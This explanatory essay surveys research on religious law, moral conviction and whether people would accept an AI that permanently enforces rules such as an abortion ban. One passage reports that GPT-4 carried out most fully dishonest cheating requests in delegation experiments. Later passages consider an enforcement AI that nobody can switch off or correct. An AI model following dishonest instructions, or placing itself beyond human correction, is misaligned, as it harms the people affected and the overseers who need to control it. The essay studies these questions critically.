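"Influence" is vague, and someone who wants the Bible to influence the law may be thinking of help for the poor. Pew learned more by following up with a question about which should prevail if the religious text and the will of the people conflict. In Bangladesh, 77% of adults chose the Quran. Nigerians favoured the Quran by 34% to 21%, while Turks were about evenly divided. In Sri Lanka, only 17% chose Buddhist dharma (the Buddha's teachings and the practices that come from them), and 42% chose the will of the people. Yet in Pew's 2022 survey of the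 region, 80% of Sri Lankan Buddhists had favoured basing the law on dharma. Many of them apparently want religious law only as long as the public agrees with it.

Even people who put scripture first may still want to keep elections and a parliament that can revise laws. Pew Research Center's *What role should religion play in Muslim- and Jewish-majority countries?* reports that 86% of Bangladeshis think their country can be both a Muslim state and a democracy, and that 77% would put the Quran above the will of the people. At least 63% must therefore hold both views.

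Pew has asked Muslims whether sharia, or Islamic law, has only one true interpretation, though it has not measured fundamentalism itself. In Pew Research Center's *Beliefs About Sharia*, national levels of belief in a single interpretation don't closely match support for making sharia the law of the land. In Azerbaijan, 65% of Muslims believed in a single interpretation, but 8% wanted sharia as the law of the land. Iraqi Muslims were split over interpretation, by 46% to 48%, but 91% wanted sharia. Within many countries, Muslims who prayed several times a day were more likely to hold each of these views, so individuals who hold one may still tend to hold the other.

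### Who would have to obey

The same survey asked Muslims who wanted sharia as national law whether it should apply to non-Muslims too. At least half said yes in only five of 21 countries, with the highest share, 74%, in Egypt. These percentages leave out Muslims who didn't want sharia in the first place. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough share of all Muslims who wanted to impose it on everyone:

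| Country | Want sharia as official law | Supporters who would apply it to non-Muslims | Share of all Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 99% | 61% | 60% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 50% | 36% |
| Pakistan | 84% | 34% | 29% |
| Thailand (Muslim areas only) | 77% | 24% | 18% |
| Russia (Muslim republics only) | 42% | 22% | 9% |
| Kazakhstan | 10% | 19% | 2% |

The interviews in these countries date from 2011 and 2012, according to Pew Research Center's *The World’s Muslims*, so opinion may have changed considerably.

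People who would exempt non-Muslims from sharia can still favour punishing Muslims who leave the faith. In Pakistan, 76% of sharia's supporters favoured executing people who convert from Islam, more than twice the share who would apply sharia to non-Muslims. In Indonesia, 18% of supporters favoured execution and 50% favoured applying sharia to everyone. A survey about permanent enforcement would therefore have to ask separately about people of other faiths and about believers who lose their faith.

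In 2024, Pew asked whether sharia should be the official law for Muslims. About nine in ten Indonesian Muslims said yes, but only 32% of Turkish Muslims did. In 2022, nearly two-thirds of Indonesian Muslims had wanted sharia as the law of the land, and the narrower wording in 2024 may explain much of the increase. In Israel, about a third of Jews wanted halakha, or Jewish law, to be the state law for Jews, including about nine in ten ultra-Orthodox and other religious Jews but only 4% of secular ones.

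None of this shows that Muslims are more willing than Christians to impose religious law on people outside their faith, because Pew asked only Muslims about this. In Brazil, 58% of Christians wanted the Bible to have a great deal of influence on the law, and a national law based on the Bible would normally apply to non-Christians too.

### Leaving punishment to God

A person can want everyone to obey God and still think enforcement is God's job. *Outsourcing punishment to God* (Laurin, Shariff and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this belief makes people less willing to punish wrongdoers themselves. In one experiment, 55 students each received $10 and could spend some of it to penalise a player who shared money unfairly. Each dollar they spent would cost that player three dollars.

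Some students answered questions about religion before the game and others afterwards. Among those who answered before, students who believed more strongly that God controls events spent less on punishment, but students who were more religious in general spent more. Among those who answered afterwards, neither made a detectable difference. In another experiment, 72 Americans were asked how much tax money the state should spend on catching and punishing an executive who stole from his company. People who believed more strongly in a controlling God again supported punishment less if they had just answered questions about that belief, but supported it more if they had not.

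Another study suggested a reason. People who agreed that punishing moral failings is "up to our maker" punished less if they had just been thinking about this. Their views on free will and on whether bad deeds deserve punishment made no difference.

The samples were small, and the researchers randomly assigned only the order of the questions, not the beliefs. Their main questions were also about whether God controls events, not whether he punishes people. The review *Religion and Morality* cites earlier research that found evidence against the theory. In that research, people who saw God as a powerful dispenser of justice were more likely to support the death penalty, while people who felt close to a loving God were less likely to. *Outsourcing punishment to karma*, a preregistered experiment with 1,603 American and Singaporean adults, provides better support for the theory. Participants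 prompted to think about karma, a supernatural force that punishes misdeeds, were less inclined to punish selfishness.

### Whether forced virtue is worth anything

The main religious argument against compulsion is that God wants sincere faith, and force can produce only obedience. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval Catholic theologian, held that nobody should force Jews or pagans to become Christians, because belief depends on the will. Muslims who make a similar case often quote the Quran, "There is no compulsion in religion". In Buddhist teaching, karma depends on intention, so a man would seem to earn no merit if a machine stops him from stealing. The Indian emperor Ashoka, who embraced Buddhism in the third century BC, recorded on a pillar that he had promoted virtue by both rules and persuasion, and that persuasion had achieved far more.

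Religious thinkers have also defended compulsion. Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, at first opposed using the law against a rival Christian sect. He changed his mind after seeing people join the Catholic Church out of fear and later become sincere members. Aquinas thought heretics, unlike Jews and pagans, could be forced to keep the faith they had already accepted. Classical Muslim jurists similarly allowed Christians and Jews to keep their religion but treated leaving Islam as a crime.

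Jewish law requires a husband to grant a divorce willingly, yet in some cases a court could have him beaten until he said he was willing. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides defended this practice by arguing that the consent was real, because deep down the man wanted to obey God's law and the beating only overcame the impulse that stopped him. The designer of an AI that enforced religious rules could make the same argument about everyone, claiming that the AI gave people what their better selves wanted.

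Augustine's argument is harder to use for permanent enforcement than for a temporary law. He justified force on the grounds that sincere belief followed it, and the obvious way to test sincerity is to remove the threat and see what people do. That test would be impossible if a machine enforced the rules permanently.

The Catholic Church eventually took a position that doesn't depend on whether force works. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to freedom from coercion in religion, even if they neglect their duty to seek the truth. It still allowed governments to limit religious practice to protect public order.

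These arguments protect worship and belief much better than they protect conduct that believers think harms somebody else. The woman can agree that forced prayer is worthless and still want to prevent abortions. Her religion gives her a much stronger reason to refuse a machine that would make her neighbour go to church than one that would stop her neighbour from having an abortion.

Some traditions also object to the surveillance that enforcement would require. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali retold a story about the caliph Umar, who climbed over a wall and caught a man sinning at home. The man said that he had committed one sin but Umar had committed three: spying, not using the door and entering without a greeting. Umar left him alone. A Muslim who takes this story seriously could believe in forbidding public wrongdoing and still object to an AI that searches for private sins, or to cameras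 used to enforce a dress code.

### An AI in God's place

Laurin and colleagues describe the gods of the major religions as ideal punishers because they see everything, are never wrong about morality and have unlimited power. An AI built for permanent enforcement would imitate their ability to see everything and their power, but not their moral infallibility. Nobody appears to have asked believers whether they would regard such an AI as a substitute for God's enforcement or as a usurper, so any answer must be inferred.

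If religious people saw AI enforcement as a substitute for God's punishment, those who already trust God to punish wrongdoers would have little need for it, and reminding them of God's justice should reduce their support. AI enforcement might appeal more to religious people who doubt that God intervenes. But this reasoning applies only to punishment, not prevention, since a woman who is sure that God will judge a doctor for harming a child may still want to save the child.

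There is also some reason to expect believers to see an AI that enforces religious rules as usurping God's role. *Third-party punishment, vigilante justice, or karma?* found that people viewed punishment by a human third party far more negatively than supernatural punishment, especially when the punisher didn't know about the victim's past wrongdoing. An AI that watched everyone would know about past wrongdoing, but people would have built it and chosen its rules, so believers might judge it as they would a human vigilante. They might instead see it as God's instrument, as many have seen kings and courts.

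Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a papal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), discusses AI and human dignity. OSV News' *Pope Leo's AI Encyclical Warns of Temptation to Build Future Excluding God* (2026) reports that he compared the attempt to build an AI future without God to the Tower of Babel. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), he also warned that AI could weaken democracy.

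The comparison with Babel might not trouble the woman, who would say that her machine served God. A passage that Lopez quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* should trouble her more. In it, the pope wants "human intelligence, with its conscience and freedom" always to guide technology and determine its limits. Even if her machine enforced Catholic teaching on abortion perfectly, people could not set new limits on it if nobody could switch it off.

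Many Catholics disagree with popes, so the encyclical doesn't show what Catholics would choose. Researchers could show the passage to half of a group of Catholics who oppose abortion, then ask the whole group about the machine. If religious convictions depend on authority, as Skitka and her colleagues believe, the passage should reduce support for the machine most among people whose opposition to abortion is religious but not strongly moral.

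## What changes when a machine does the enforcing

An abortion ban needs police officers to arrest doctors, prosecutors to charge them and juries to convict them. The abortion machine would need none of these people. The woman from the first section might find it easier to impose her view if she never had to send an officer to anyone's door. She might also find it harder, since many people dislike leaving moral matters to machines. There is evidence for both effects, but the studies closest to her choice are experiments about companies' ethical rules.

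### Distance from the act

People find it easier to do wrong from a distance. A manager who tells his staff to hit a sales target "whatever it takes" doesn't have to lie to a customer himself, or even say he wants anyone to. Responsibility also spreads out, because he can blame the staff if the lies are discovered, and they can say they were following orders. An AI could add to both effects. Its owner doesn't have to see what it does, and can blame the machine or the company that built it.

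Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, looked for this in 13 experiments on cheating. In the first, 597 people reported ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six got 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had to let a machine do it. They instructed the machine in one of three ways:

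| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated about as much as people who had no choice. The dial let them ask for cheating without spelling it out. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the experiments, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that AI creates a "convenient moral distance".

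How vague the instructions are may matter more than whether a machine or a person carries them out. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, they asked human helpers to cheat about as often as they asked an AI to. In a later experiment, people earned money and owed 35% of it as a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human helper to declare 85.0%, a small but detectable difference.

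Human and machine helpers differed much more in whether they obeyed. GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests in the die game and 61% in the tax game. People carried out 42% and 26%, even though they could earn a bonus by obeying. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Köbis and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding cheating made the models they tested less obedient. But the owner of a machine that enforces an abortion ban would be unlikely to forbid it from following her own instructions. An obedient machine would appeal to anyone who wants the ban applied without exceptions.

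### Why enforcing a rule differs from cheating

People who cheat for money usually know they are doing something wrong. Köbis and colleagues explain their results by saying that people are uncomfortable seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction helps them avoid that discomfort. The woman thinks that preventing abortions is right. If she feels no guilt about that goal, distancing herself from it can't reduce her guilt. She has no reason to be vague about the goal, and might be proud to announce it.

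Distance could still make her more willing to accept the means. She might refuse to order a search of a teenager's bedroom, or hesitate to block a drug that doctors use for miscarriages as well as abortions. If she only had to tell the machine to prevent every abortion, she could leave those choices to it and never learn what it had done. An experiment could ask some opponents of abortion to write the machine's rules case by case, and others only to set its goal. If the cheating results carry over, those who only set the goal would accept harsher enforcement, because they would not have had to approve each part of it.

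Even in the cheating experiments, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future than delegate it, having tried both. But reporting die rolls takes a few seconds, whereas nobody could personally prevent every abortion in the world. The woman would have to delegate, so her choice is between a machine and other people.

### Deciding and enforcing

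Many people object to a machine making a moral decision even when the decision turns out well. In the nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked North Americans about life-and-death driving decisions, parole, surgery and drone strikes. People rated the acceptability of leaving parole decisions to a committee at 3.42 out of 5, and to a computer at 1.80. In another study, a doctor or a computer chose a risky operation that saved a child from paralysis. People still rated the doctor as the more acceptable decision-maker, by 3.43 to 2.71.

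Bigman and Gray attribute this partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Giving a computer an expressive voice and saying that it had emotions did not make its decisions significantly more acceptable. A higher success rate did, but only when people compared the computer directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. The success rate had no detectable effect on the ratings of people who rated only one of them.

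In another study, 100 people chose who should decide about the child's operation. Four chose the computer alone, 32 the doctor alone and 64 a doctor advised by the computer. In the most popular option, a person had the final say, which permanent enforcement rules out. But these studies predate ChatGPT, and people who now consult AI every day may be less wary of it.

The abortion machine's owner would already have decided whether abortion is wrong, so the machine would only have to enforce that decision. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that people judge AI more kindly when it only upholds rules that somebody else made. In one of their experiments, people read about a shoe company that used either an AI or an executive to check that its suppliers behaved ethically. They were slightly more willing to buy the shoes if the checker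 was an AI (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). In a similar study about a bank, participants suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives than the executive (3.02 against 4.36).

The comparison put the humans at a disadvantage, because participants also read that the company paid its executives according to its profits. A later experiment dropped the executive and asked 302 Americans to choose directly between an AI and a man called Everett, on a scale where 0 favoured Everett and 100 favoured the AI. The average was 34.5 when the job was to decide what counted as acceptable treatment of workers, and 46.9 when it was to apply rules the company had already adopted. People objected much less to an AI that enforced rules than to one that made them, but 46.9 is too close to 50 to show a preference for either the AI or the man.

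If moral conviction works the same way, the woman could accept the machine because it had no opinions of its own. She might suspect a prosecutor of wanting to be re-elected or a policeman of taking bribes, and think a machine would do neither. But the machine's builders could have ulterior motives, and nobody could correct what they had built.

Over time, artificial wombs and other new technologies would also raise cases that the original rule didn't cover. A machine that nobody can instruct would have to decide those cases itself as well as enforce the rule, and deciding is the role people least want an AI to have.

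### Opposition that benefits don't change

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI, which a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. People say much the same about sacred values. The researchers also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found at least as much moral language about AI as about vaccines or genetically modified food.

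Most participants weren't opponents of AI, and only some of the opponents rejected it regardless of its benefits, so the people who did must be a minority. They may also be more flexible than they say, as Baron and Leshner found when they pressed people about their absolute values. Attitudes to the four uses tended to go together, which *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* interprets as a sign of a general moral reaction to AI. If that is right, some people who strongly oppose abortion would refuse to have a machine enforce their view because it is an AI, much as a pacifist might refuse to defend a just cause with a gun.

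In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build AI for particular jobs or health uses, and why. They distinguish cost-benefit reasoning, such as "it would save time", from rule-based reasoning, such as "it would be wrong for a machine to do this". People who rejected a use were more likely than those who accepted it to give a rule-based reason.

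This doesn't show that the rules caused the rejections, since someone who already dislikes the idea of an AI teacher may look for a principle afterwards to justify it. Opinion also depended heavily on the job. The published averages imply that, of the 100 people who considered the jobs, 83 approved of an AI for technical support, 58 for deciding who is eligible for government benefits, and 38 for teaching primary school. The benefits job most resembles enforcement, because it involves applying official rules to people who may suffer from the result. But people who think they have been wrongly refused benefits can usually appeal to a human being.

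Rule-based thinking could lead the woman to refuse the machine or to accept it. She would refuse it if she followed a rule against letting machines judge people, but she might accept it, whatever the side effects, if her rule was that nobody may kill an unborn child. If she holds both rules, the research on AI doesn't show which she would follow.

### Judging the person who gives the instructions

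The woman would not be a bystander watching a machine, because she would have chosen what it does. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people judge a machine's action differently when they are reminded of the humans behind it. They asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway train carrying four miners. Diverting it would save the four but kill another miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four cases:

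| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People were equally likely to permit the repairman and the robot to sacrifice the miner. This is compatible with the aversion that Bigman and Gray found, because they asked whether a machine should be making the decision at all, whereas Chen and Xie asked which choice was right once the robot was at the switch. A person could think that the robot should save the four miners and still wish a human were there instead.

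Approval fell when participants read about the engineers. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to a stricter standard because they can think in advance, whereas a repairman has to act in seconds. The drop was only about eight or nine percentage points when participants were asked what was permissible, and some individual comparisons were barely statistically significant. Most participants still approved of the engineers' choice to sacrifice one miner.

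This finding suggests that a machine can only partly hide its owner's responsibility. The cheating experiments concern how people feel about their own instructions, while the train experiment concerns how they judge someone else's. The woman might feel that the machine was responsible for turning a patient away from a clinic, but her neighbour would remember who had programmed it. Campaigners against the machine could therefore gain support by naming its owner and designers instead of talking about "the algorithm".

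### Whether people expect a smarter machine to be a better one

People may become more willing to trust AI with moral matters as it becomes more capable. Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 people for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*. Most of the studies described an AI as more or less intelligent and asked how moral it would be. People expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. They reasonably thought it would understand moral rules better, but they also thought it would care more about helping others and avoiding harm.

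Many AI safety researchers reject the second expectation. They argue that an AI could be extremely good at achieving its goals whatever those goals are, a view called the orthogonality thesis. For example, making a chess program better at chess doesn't give it the goal of helping people. Developers can train an AI to behave well, but then its good behaviour comes from the training rather than from its intelligence.

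Even with this effect, people thought AI would be less moral than a human. In an early study, Myers and Everett had some people read that experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence, and others that it never would. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant as moral as a human, the first group rated future AI at −1.16 and the second at −1.65. The first group also trusted AI more (3.80 against 3.26 out of 7) but thought it more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). People seem to be more hopeful about an AI's motives when they expect it to be more intelligent, but also more afraid of its power.

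The woman might instead prefer an AI that works out the answer for itself. If she is a naive realist about abortion, she may expect a very intelligent AI to agree with her, which would give her less reason to fix its values. Her neighbour could support the same AI because he expects it to side with him. They would discover their mistake only when the AI reached a conclusion, and at least one of them would probably then decide that it was less intelligent than they had thought.

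### Being judged by a machine

Anyone who would use a machine to enforce their values should also consider being subject to it. In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2022) asked a representative sample of 446 people in Britain whether it was acceptable for AI to score traits such as bravery and sexism. For moral traits, this was judged unacceptable in 40% of answers and acceptable in 26%, leaving about a third undecided. People were more likely to accept the scoring if they expected it to be accurate.

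They doubted the scores would be accurate for them, because they thought their own morals were unusual. In another experiment, researchers sorted 495 Americans into 16 types based on their answers to questions about their moral views. When the participants guessed how common their own type was, 88% guessed too low. In a further experiment, people who thought AI would have more trouble with unusual characters usually expected it to score their own less accurately. Better technology might not remove this objection, since people could still believe they were exceptions.

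People might accept a machine that prevents burglary even if they would hate for it to grade their honesty, because stopping an act is different from scoring a person's character. But the abortion machine would have to judge people's intentions, such as whether a woman wanted a drug to end a pregnancy or to treat a miscarriage. The owner may assume that it will misjudge only other people, but it could also block a prescription for her own daughter.

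### Cameras, drones and the hijab in Iran

Iran has used technology to enforce a religious rule on people who reject it. Its law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, who was 22, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Mass protests followed, and the UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on the state's response.

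In March 2025 the mission reported that Iran was using drones to look for uncovered women in Tehran and the south. The authorities had also installed facial recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran. A mobile app called Nazer let the police and approved members of the public report a car carrying an uncovered woman. They entered the number plate, place and time, and the system sent the car's owner a text message warning that the police would impound the car if the owner ignored the message. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

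The app distances enforcers from the women they report. Informers don't have to confront anybody, and the car's owner receives a message instead of a visit from an officer. The case shows that a government can combine machines with informers so that supporters of a rule can help impose it with almost no effort or risk. The state had already enforced the rule with patrols for decades, so the case doesn't show that this distance made anyone more eager to enforce it.

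People also remained in charge. Informers chose whom to report, and police officers impounded the cars. Politicians could change course, which permanent enforcement would have made impossible. In December 2024, after an internal dispute, the authorities suspended a new law with much harsher penalties for breaking the dress code.

The Iranian state's actions are poor evidence of what Iranians want. In a 2020 survey by GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands, 72% of respondents opposed compulsory hijab and 15% wanted the law to require it. GAMAAN recruited people online, where opponents of the government may be easier to reach, and adjusted the results to match the literate adult population. The Iranian president's office published a report in 2018 that found less opposition, with about half of Iranians saying the government should not interfere in what women wear.

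Even the 15% who wanted a legal requirement had not endorsed drones or facial recognition. Some of them may think a camera is less brutal than the morality police, while others may object to a machine that watches their wives and daughters. A survey could separate these groups by asking supporters of the law whether they would rather have an officer, a neighbour with an app or an automatic camera enforce it.

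## What people say when asked whose values an AI should follow

So far the woman has had to choose between making her own view of abortion permanent and leaving the machine off. She could also ask for an AI that carried out whatever people decided by voting, debating or thinking for a long time. Each of these is a reflection procedure, a way of settling moral disagreement that doesn't fix the answer in advance. If her neighbour agreed to the same procedure, neither would need to finish a machine before the other.

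### Accepting a result one thinks is wrong

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe ran the first of three surveys on this idea, supervised by Beth Barnes at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans who did small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

More than 80% of respondents thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change their mind on a moral belief within ten years. Most of those who found early abortion acceptable said they would still think so if strong scientific evidence showed that the foetus was conscious.

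Respondents then said how far they agreed with seven statements that began "A good social policy" and ended like this:

- "is created by a representative body of the people", such as an elected government.
- "is the result of a debate between disagreeing, well-intentioned experts".
- "comes from thinking really long about the issue".
- "is one that most people consent to".
- "maximizes happiness".
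- "is created by a team of world-class experts".
- "is one that my friends and family agree with".

Maximising happiness is a moral standard rather than a procedure, and two people who accept it can still disagree about which policy meets it.

Respondents first rated the statements without further details. They then imagined a future society in which everyone was much smarter than today's smartest people, considered every perspective and wanted the best solution. Finally, they imagined that this society came to the opposite view from theirs, first on moral questions in general and then on abortion.

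On average, respondents agreed with all seven statements at the start, and agreed more when they imagined the future society. Their agreement fell when the result contradicted their own view, and further when the subject was abortion. Even then, they leaned towards agreement on average with every statement except the one about friends and family. The workshop paper *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* takes this as evidence that people may support AI that follows a reflection procedure instead of individual beliefs.

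The survey result seems to conflict with the courtroom experiments, where students judged a verdict mainly by whether it was correct. But the survey's statements were abstract, and Prothro and Grigg found in 1960 that people who agree on democratic principles can still disagree sharply about specific cases.

The average also may not show how the people most likely to want the abortion machine responded. It would still lean towards agreement if the 20% who condemned abortion most strongly had all strongly rejected a result that went against them, while everyone else mildly accepted one. But about 65% of respondents had a strong view on abortion one way or the other, and the average would have been negative if all of them had strongly rejected the procedures. At least some people with strong views were therefore willing to accept a result they disliked.

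The sample did not represent the country, and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. The imaginary society is a bigger problem. If people wiser than anyone alive considered every perspective and concluded that abortion was acceptable, the woman would have reason to suspect that she was mistaken. A vote in Missouri would not give her that reason. Agreeing with the wise society is therefore closer to taking expert advice than to accepting a decision she is sure is wrong.

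The vast majority of respondents also thought that each procedure would produce results a bit more like their current view, much as people expect public opinion to move toward their own views. The more they expected this, the more they tended to approve of the procedure. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation can account for less than a quarter of the variation in approval. It may still have affected answers to the abortion question, because respondents who read that the procedure had gone against their view could have privately doubted that this would ever happen.

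### Changing who decides

In October 2022 Hobbhahn and Landgrebe published a second survey, designed partly to challenge their own result. Approval stayed about the same when they reversed the order of the answers, and when they asked how good the policy would be instead of whether respondents agreed. This makes it less likely that respondents were simply agreeing with whatever they read. A reminder to answer truthfully had no meaningful effect either.

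Approval fell when respondents read that the decision-makers' political or moral views differed from their own, when they were reminded that people have flaws, and when they were told that the procedure would contradict their view on abortion. The woman may think well of democracy partly because she imagines people like herself voting. This resembles authority independence, although respondents reacted to the decision-makers' beliefs as well as to the result.

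The largest change came when the researchers replaced the wise future humans with "benevolent AIs" that were just as intelligent, well educated and well intentioned, and that also considered every perspective. Respondents agreed much less with the procedures than people in the earlier survey had when humans were in charge. This fits people's general dislike of machines making moral decisions. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people seem willing to give power to a procedure as long as they think trustworthy humans control it.

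Respondents may have had reasons other than distrust of AI. In the human version everyone in society was wise, so ordinary citizens could take part in the decisions, whereas in the AI version every decision-maker was an AI. It is also unclear what "a representative body of the people" would mean in such a society. Some respondents may have objected to losing self-government, in which case they would have objected just as much to rule by a small group of benevolent professors. They would have the same reason to reject the abortion machine, which would also take away self-government.

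### Choosing an AI's instructions

The team's third survey, published in March 2023, was the first to cover how developers should instruct a powerful AI. Its 1,000 American respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT. They read about an AI that was much smarter than humans, "neither good nor evil", and extremely good at fulfilling the intent of its instructions. It was a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. The team asked what its instructions should be and how much people would trust it.

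There were five possible instructions. The table lists them from most to least popular and shows how a government adviser would apply each to one of the survey's own examples, whether abortion should be legal:

| Rank | What the AI follows | How it would answer the abortion question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever it believes has the best outcome for society | It works out the answer itself |
| 2–3 (about equal) | What a wide range of people say they prefer | It asks the public |
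| 2–3 (about equal) | What its users would do after thinking for a very long time | It predicts what officials would conclude |
| 4 | Its users' own values | It applies what officials already believe |
| 5 | Whatever the company that made it wants | It applies the company's view |

Following the users' own values was fairly popular for the other kinds of AI but less popular for the government adviser. The team sees this as a warning that people expect different things from an AI that affects everyone than from one that serves an individual.

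This is the closest the three surveys come to the woman's choice, but it doesn't show that people would hesitate to have an AI follow their own values, because none of the five options was "my own values". The users of a government adviser are officials, so the woman might reject an adviser that followed its users' values because she expects her opponents to hold office, and she might still welcome one that followed her own.

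The most popular instruction is also very open to interpretation. The woman and her neighbour could both support an AI that seeks the best outcome for society, and each might expect a very intelligent AI to take their side. The team makes a similar point about religious opponents, who would all gladly let God settle their moral disputes because each expects God to agree with them. The team hopes that such agreement could prevent conflict over AI, though it might end once the AI gives its answer.

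In the 2022 survey, people disliked AI decision-makers, yet here they favoured the instruction that left the most to an AI's judgement. The AIs' roles may explain the difference, since a government can ignore an adviser and a customer can ignore an assistant, whereas the AIs in the earlier survey made every decision. The list of instructions also had no option for saying that an AI shouldn't have the job at all.

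### A chatbot that shares one's views

Researchers have since asked many more people about AI, mostly about chatbots. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Each wrote a few sentences telling an AI how it should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Some people (12%) wanted customisation, which ranged from using a different tone at work to learning about the user, and 5% wanted obedience. One person asked for answers that matched their religious views.

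In only 1% of the answers, respondents asked for an AI that influenced people, while in 18% they rejected influence or bias. Many of those who rejected it wanted the AI to leave decisions to humans. This counts mildly against the idea that most people want AI to spread their values. But the answers averaged only 40 words, and people give their first thoughts when they write so little, so someone who doesn't mention making other people obey may not have considered it.

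People who ask for truth or neutrality may want different things. Some respondents wanted expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular or politically incorrect facts. Those who complained about bias disagreed about its source, blaming Western data, a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" or a "woke/liberal" one. Naive realists, who believe they see the world objectively, may stop correcting an AI for bias once it agrees with them.

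*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked with chatbots, and shared opinions were central to which ones they preferred. The conversations lasted at most five minutes and the researchers avoided polarising topics, so the experiment doesn't show how the woman would react to a chatbot that defended abortion. Still, she could ask for an accurate chatbot and choose one that agrees with her without seeing any difference between the two.

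The wish for an AI that shares one's values can also be quite modest. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the answer they preferred from four. Some answers differed in whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and others in whether they stressed personal freedom or security. In the paper's example of the first difference, a user is struggling with a loss, and one reply might offer the support of faith while another might say that healing takes time.

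Preferences varied widely within every country, although the typical person scored close to the middle. Someone who chose religious answers half the time and secular answers the other half would also score in the middle, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that people liked balanced answers. The 21 AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly gave secular answers that stressed personal freedom, and in English they matched only 41% of people's preferences. A devout user who wants a chatbot that respects her faith may therefore want only what secular users already have, since she can prefer a religious answer about grief without wanting her neighbour to receive one.

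### Balanced answers and binding rules

A chatbot can try to be fair to all its users even though it can't share all their opinions. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. When someone asks about a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. As an invented example, an answer about abortion would fail if 80% of pro-choice readers and 40% of pro-life readers considered it fair. An answer with 65% approval on both sides would do better, and one with 70% on both sides would be better still.

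Evidence suggests that people like balanced answers, or at least rarely hate them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), participants gave very low approval to 14% of one-sided answers, 7% of an AI's default answers and 4% of balanced ones. People who liked balanced answers often praised them for being impartial, even when they disagreed with the answer. Some participants complained that the least popular answers applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which felt dehumanising. People with sacred values would probably object for the same reason.

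Balance is much harder once an AI enforces something. A chatbot can explain both sides of the abortion debate in one answer, but a machine that controls clinics must either prevent an abortion or let it happen. The woman's neighbour might call letting it happen neutral because it forces nobody to have an abortion, but she would say that it favours his side by letting children die. The popularity of balanced chatbots and the requests for neutral ones don't show what people would want from the machine.

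### Rules for an AI that everyone uses

AI companies have also asked the public about the rules for a shared chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an early experiment in which people proposed and voted on principles for an AI to follow, and the company then trained a model on their opinions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

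OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later project by the company, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts that touched on contested values. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The biggest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

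The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced that interpretation. It also notes that participants gave their own preferences on particular prompts and did not necessarily consider effects on society, such as large-scale political persuasion. Someone might like a chatbot that argues forcefully for her party but be alarmed if it did the same for millions of voters.

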